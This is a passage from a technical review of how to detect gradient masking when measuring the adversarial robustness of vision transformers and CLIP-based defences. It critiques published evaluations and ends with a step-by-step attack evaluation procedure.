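Guesmi and Shafique ran a finite-difference test on the ViT-B/16 version of DRIFT, their defence with randomly chosen filters. They tested each ImageNet image along ten random directions of length 1, using three step sizes. The gradient had a median length of 1.67, with 90% of values between 0.44 and 5.72. The table gives the difference between the predicted and measured slopes.

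| Step η | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.0118 | 0.0263 |
| 0.001 | 0.0077 | 0.0123 | 0.0251 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0048 | 0.0157 | 0.0411 |

The paper concluded that the gradients are informative and not masked. But a gradient of length 1.67 typically predicts a slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction v, so a gradient of all zeros could have done as well on this test. Setting v to the gradient's direction would have been more revealing, since the predicted slope would then be 1.67, nearly 400 times larger.

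The test also used BPDA, replacing the filters with the identity function in the backward pass. It therefore compared the real slope with an approximate gradient, and some of the mismatch may arise only because the identity approximates the filters poorly. The strongest attack on this model did not use that approximation, so the test did not cover the gradient that attack used.

The steps were also tiny. Moving 0.01 along a direction of length 1 changes a typical pixel value by about 0.000026, roughly 600 times less than the budget of 4/255. Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss along two random perpendicular directions, out to a distance of 3/255, and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. If those directions also had length 1, the plot covers a similarly tiny region. Almost any differentiable function looks flat at that scale, even one with fine ripples that could mislead PGD.

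### BPDA on a model that is already differentiable

Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for models containing a layer with no useful derivative. The attacker replaces that layer in the backward pass only. In their 2021 study of vision transformers, Mahmood and colleagues used BPDA "to ensure gradient masking is not occurring in the self-attention layers" or elsewhere in the model. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD, and BiT is a ResNet pretrained on a large image collection.

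| Model | PGD | BPDA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 0.0% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.2% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

Mahmood and colleagues found BPDA weaker than PGD on every model and dataset they tested, including the convolutional networks. This is little evidence about attention, because the result depends on which component the attacker replaces and with what. Every component of a standard vision transformer has a derivative, so there is no obvious one to replace. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* describes BPDA's general method and names no transformer component. If the replacement had the same derivative as the original, BPDA would use the same gradient as PGD, and any difference in the results would come from the step rule. Mahmood and colleagues ran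 BPDA for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.5, and PGD for 20 steps of 0.00155.

The conclusion that these transformers are not robust still holds, because APGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack both reduced accuracy to 0%. Masking could not have inflated a result of 0%, so BPDA was unnecessary.

BPDA can still be useful on a differentiable model. Athalye and colleagues say in a footnote that an attacker may use it on any network "to obtain a more useful gradient". For a saturated head, the natural replacement is the softer softmax described earlier. If the attack fails, that shows only that this replacement did not help, so evaluators should always state what they replaced.

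### Other losses and more steps

Changing the loss is the best test for masking at the output softmax. The evaluator repeats the attack with the margin loss, DLR or MIFPE, or runs targeted cross-entropy against each wrong class. A drop in robust accuracy of tens of points is strong evidence of masking, while a drop of a few points may only mean that the new loss suits the model better. The test misses saturated attention because the gradient of any loss on the output logits passes through the same heads. Attention-Fool avoids this by acting on the attention logits.

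Running an attack for more steps shows whether it had converged. Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps of 0.00155, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.031, exactly the budget. If the attack started from the original image, a pixel could reach that limit only if all 20 steps moved it in the same direction. This may explain why ViT-L-16 kept 1.2% accuracy under PGD but none under APGD. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many an attack needed to converge.

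If accuracy keeps falling as the number of attack steps increases, the figure measured with fewer steps was too high. Accuracy that stays level is less informative, because an attack with a zero gradient also produces this result. Random restarts help when the gradient is zero only near the original image, or when the attack gets stuck in a poor local optimum.

A stronger attack can also seem to do worse when it optimises something other than the reported score. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from spiking neurons, by lowering its total confidence in its detections. Ten steps of PGD reduced its mean average precision from 0.528 to 0.042, while 100 steps of APGD reduced it only to 0.056. However, APGD removed 89% of the detections and PGD only 29%, so APGD did much better on the objective they were optimising. Kang and Baek argue that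 this is not gradient masking, partly because more steps steadily removed more detections. Comparing attacks by the loss they optimise would help avoid this kind of false alarm.

### Very large budgets

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of ε = 1 can replace the image with any other, so robust accuracy should be zero. If accuracy stays above zero at that budget, or rises as the budget grows, the attack is failing at those budgets.

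A rise in accuracy at a larger budget does not prove that the attack failed at the budget the evaluator reports. In the ballot study, an attack using cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of a VGG-16, a convolutional network, to 0% at 64/255 but only to 45.3% at 255/255. At 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, however, accuracy under cross-entropy and the margin loss differed by at most 0.3 points, so whatever went wrong at 255/255 had not affected those budgets.

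Accuracy falling to zero at large perturbation budgets is weak evidence that gradients are not masked. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images before classification, argues that if a model fails at larger budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be genuine. Such a failure rules out an attack that never works, but a partly masked gradient can still guide a successful attack when the budget is large. At very large budgets, even the attack's random starting noise can cause many errors.

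### Attacks without the model's gradient

Square Attack and other gradient-free attacks can expose masking when they beat PGD. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* reports a similar check with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced every tested model's accuracy to 30% or less. PGD and APGD had already brought accuracy lower, so the check gave no sign of masking.

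If a gradient-free attack does worse than PGD, the gradient may still be masked. In Lovisotto and colleagues' patch tests, random search was far weaker than PGD, even though PGD itself missed much of the models' vulnerability. Randomness in the model can also disrupt a gradient-free search, as it did with Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles.

Square can test for gradient masking only if it queries the defended model. Guesmi and Shafique list it among the attacks in which the attacker knows the classifier but not DRIFT's filters. The ViT-B/16 version of DRIFT kept 77.3% accuracy under Square. If Square queried only the classifier without the filters, it tested whether the resulting adversarial images also fool the defended model, not whether DRIFT masks gradients.

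*Keep It Real* includes a control that replaces the gradient with random noise. For one compression method, the attack worked about as well with noise as with the real gradient, which suggested masking. The control detects gradients that are almost useless. It would probably miss a saturated head, because the remaining gradient still gives a much better direction than noise.

### Transferred images

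In a transfer test, the evaluator makes adversarial images using another model and runs the model under test on them. If the tested model misclassifies these images more often than images from a direct attack, the direct attack is failing to find adversarial images that exist.

A poor choice of source model makes this test weak, especially for transformers. In the 2021 study, adversarial images made on a BiT-M-R50 fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11.8% on ImageNet, although direct attacks succeeded almost every time. The source model's pretraining also matters. When the attacker trained a ViT-B-32 substitute on 10% of the CIFAR-10 data, the resulting images left ViT-L-16 with 53% accuracy if the substitute had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and 92.4% if it had not.

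The best source model for a transfer attack is often a version of the same model without the suspected cause of masking, such as the backbone without its front end, a 32-bit copy of a half-precision model, or a copy with smaller attention logits. Adversarial images made on such a copy count only if they also fool the original.

### Histograms of logit gaps

A histogram of the logit gaps shows whether the conditions for underflow or saturation exist. The evaluator should plot output gaps and attention gaps separately, mark the underflow threshold λ for the floating-point format in use, and report the share of gaps above it. Attention gaps of about 10 already matter, even without underflow.

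The histogram must come from the model and images under attack. Even then, it does not show that large gaps weakened the attack, because a head with a gap of 1,000 may contribute almost nothing to the prediction, or the attack may succeed through another route. The test also does not detect masking caused by a front end or a sharply curved loss.

### How the tests fare on the earlier cases

The table shows whether each test would reveal that the original attack was failing. An "o" marks a result researchers observed in that case or a close equivalent, and an "i" marks an inference from how the test works. "Coarse" finite differences use large steps or shift many pixels together. "One-step training" refers to a model trained on one-step attacks and first evaluated with a one-step attack.

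| Test | Output underflow | High-temperature ViT | Saturated attention | Half precision | Trained front end | One-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | yes (o) | yes (i) | no (i) | yes (i) | no (i) | no (i) |
| Finite differences, tiny steps | perhaps (i) | perhaps (i) | no (i) | yes (i) | no (i) | no (i) |
| Finite differences, coarse | perhaps (i) | perhaps (i) | perhaps (i) | perhaps (i) | yes (o) | yes (i) |
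| Different output loss | yes (o) | yes (o) | no (i) | perhaps (i) | partly (o) | no (i) |
| More steps or restarts | no (o) | no (i) | perhaps (i) | no (i) | no (o) | yes (o) |
| Very large budget | yes (o) | yes (i) | no (i) | perhaps (i) | yes (o) | perhaps (i) |
| Gradient-free attack | yes (o) | yes (o) | no (o) | perhaps (i) | yes (o) | perhaps (i) |
| Transferred images | yes (i) | yes (i) | perhaps (i) | yes (i) | yes (o) | yes (o) |
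| Logit gaps | yes (o) | yes (i) | yes (i) | perhaps (i) | no (i) | no (i) |
| Higher precision | no (i) | perhaps (i) | no (i) | yes (o) | no (i) | no (i) |

Some entries need qualification. Higher precision would not help the neural level sets model, whose typical output gaps exceed even the 64-bit threshold, but it could restore the gradient in models with smaller gaps. The "yes" for a gradient-free attack on a front end applies to single models, not to the randomised ensembles. The observed result for half precision comes mainly from convolutional networks, because the two groups working on CLIP did not isolate the effect of precision.

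The column on saturated attention assumes that saturation weakened the patch attacks, which is uncertain because momentum closed much of the gap. The attention underflow alleged by Jain and Dutta has no column because nobody has shown that it affected an attack. Most of these tests would not distinguish it from saturation, but the 64-bit attack described earlier would.

### Judging robustness by gradient structure

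Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, proposed a way to estimate robustness without attacking the model. Their measure, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), rests on the hypothesis that a robust model's gradient follows the visible structure of the image. It works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient for each image, using the model's own prediction as the label if the image has none.
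2. Keep only the signs of the gradient entries, with an option to set the weakest to zero.
3. Convert the result and the original image to greyscale, smooth both, and mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Score how well the two edge maps match, and average the scores over about ten images.

Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 image classifiers and vision-language models. It ordered 83.72% of model pairs the same way as 50-step PGD, 9.38 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Guessing would give about 50%. SGA ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on 1,000 images for a single large model. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the gradient entries, agreement with PGD fell to 62.08%, so the spatial pattern carries information.

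Agreement was lower for plain vision transformers. SGA reproduced the reference order every time within small groups of ConvNeXt and Swin models, but only 78% to 89% of the time for a group of two ViT classifiers, depending on the images. These figures are rough because two models form only one pair, and they are probably too high because Wang and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each group.

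SGA cannot replace an attack to test for gradient masking, because it uses the same gradients. Its reference rankings also come from PGD and AutoAttack, so agreement with them does not show that SGA would detect a model whose robustness both attacks overestimate. The main experiments do not include a deliberately masked model. According to the SGA paper, outsiders cannot easily influence the score, because they would have to change the model's sensitivity to its input. But a developer who trains a front end changes that sensitivity, whether intentionally or not.

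SGA could still flag models for closer study. A gradient of exactly zero has no edges, so it would score low on the overlap measure even though PGD would make the model look robust. Wang and colleagues found that the two methods persistently disagreed about one model, a ViT-L/14 that PGD ranked first of seven and SGA usually ranked fifth. An adaptive attack on that model could show whether PGD had overestimated its robustness.

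Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and measured how similar each PGD gradient was in direction to the next. At a budget of 0.1, two adversarially trained networks had similar robust accuracy, 73.0% and 75.3%, but the average similarity of their gradients at the first step was 0.76 for one and 0.20 for the other, where 1 means the same direction. Although this measure differs from SGA, the result is a reason for caution about gradient patterns in general, because it shows that networks of similar robustness can have very different gradient behaviour.

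### Attacks that leave out the defence

All of these tests assume the evaluator is attacking the right model. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a defence that corrects CLIP's image features when an input looks suspicious. The defence adds weak and strong noise to the image and measures how much more the features move under the strong noise. It also checks whether small changes, such as blurring or shifting the image, alter the prediction. If the combined score reaches 0.7, the defence averages the features of ten noisy copies and moves the original features towards and past that average.

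In the main experiments, the attacker runs PGD on CLIP without the defence, and the defended system then classifies the resulting images. The table gives average accuracy over 12 datasets.

| Budget | CLIP alone | With ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3.40% | 58.47% |
| 4/255 | 0.07% | 61.04% |
| 8/255 | 0.03% | 59.92% |
| 16/255 | 0.02% | 59.83% |

The defence gives higher accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255 than at 1/255, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of masking. An attacker with the larger budget can use any image from the 1/255 attack, so true robust accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed the 58.47% measured at 1/255. Malik and colleagues explain that weakly attacked images are harder to tell from clean ones. The defence detected 93.24% of attacked images at 1/255 and 100% at 16/255.

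The attack optimised the images against the wrong model, so the cause is not gradient masking. The attack on CLIP worked almost perfectly, which means CLIP's gradients would pass every test above. Stronger attacks do not help, because they also optimise against the wrong model. On nine of the datasets, accuracy at 16/255 was 64.25% under 100 steps of PGD, 57.19% under a Carlini-Wagner attack and 58.96% under AutoAttack.

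An adaptive attacker would account for the defence when computing the attack. They could search for an image that fools CLIP while keeping the suspicion score below 0.7, where the defence leaves the features unchanged. They could also attack the corrected features by averaging over the random noise and replacing the threshold with a smooth approximation.

Malik and colleagues justify their set-up by assuming that the attacker has the public CLIP model but does not know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) makes the same assumption for a related defence. The resulting figures show robustness against that kind of attacker, but they are not a white-box evaluation. *ATAC* (2025), which describes another way of correcting CLIP's features, also reports results against adaptive attacks.

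Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that CLIP already classified correctly and passed the rest to the defence unchanged. If the defence happened to correct one of CLIP's errors, the image counted as a success even though it had not been attacked.

### An evaluation procedure

The following order puts cheap checks first and uses the more specialised attacks only while robust accuracy remains.

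1. **Define the complete model.** Include every front end, filter, detector and source of randomness that will be present in use. This model, with its weights and attention unaltered, must classify every adversarial image. Attack all the images it classifies correctly, including any that the backbone alone gets wrong.

2. **Set the precision.** Compute gradients in 32-bit arithmetic and switch off TensorFloat-32, which PyTorch may otherwise use for speed. Sum the loss over a batch instead of averaging it. If the deployed model runs in half precision, make the images on a 32-bit copy and test them on the deployed version. Compare some gradients with their 64-bit equivalents.

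3. **Record the basic measurements.** For each image, save the output logit gap, the attention logit gaps and the share of zero gradient entries at every step. Check that PGD's proposed steps raise the margin loss, using step sizes up to the full budget.

4. **Vary the output loss.** Run a self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy, the margin loss and MIFPE, and targeted attacks on several wrong classes. Use at least 100 steps and several random starts. Keep any image that fools the model, even if a later step undoes the success.

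5. **Attack the attention.** Add momentum, then try a loss on the attention logits such as Attention-Fool's. Separately, use a softer attention softmax in the backward pass only. Run each variant with and without the ordinary classification loss, since the two can conflict.

6. **Search without gradients.** Run Square Attack on the complete model with at least 5,000 queries per image. If the model is random, average its outputs over repeated queries. Run PGD with random noise in place of the gradient as a control.

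7. **Transfer images from related models.** Use the backbone alone, a copy with scaled attention logits, and a separately trained transformer with similar pretraining. Test all the images on the complete model.

8. **Increase the budget.** Repeat the best attack at larger budgets up to ε = 1, with steps large enough to cross the whole range. If accuracy levels off above zero or rises, return to the earlier steps and design an attack for the component that seems responsible.

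9. **Combine the results image by image.** Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack at the stated budget or a smaller one. Report each attack's result separately as well, along with its precision, loss, step size, number of steps and any component it replaced, so that others can see which attack set the final figure.
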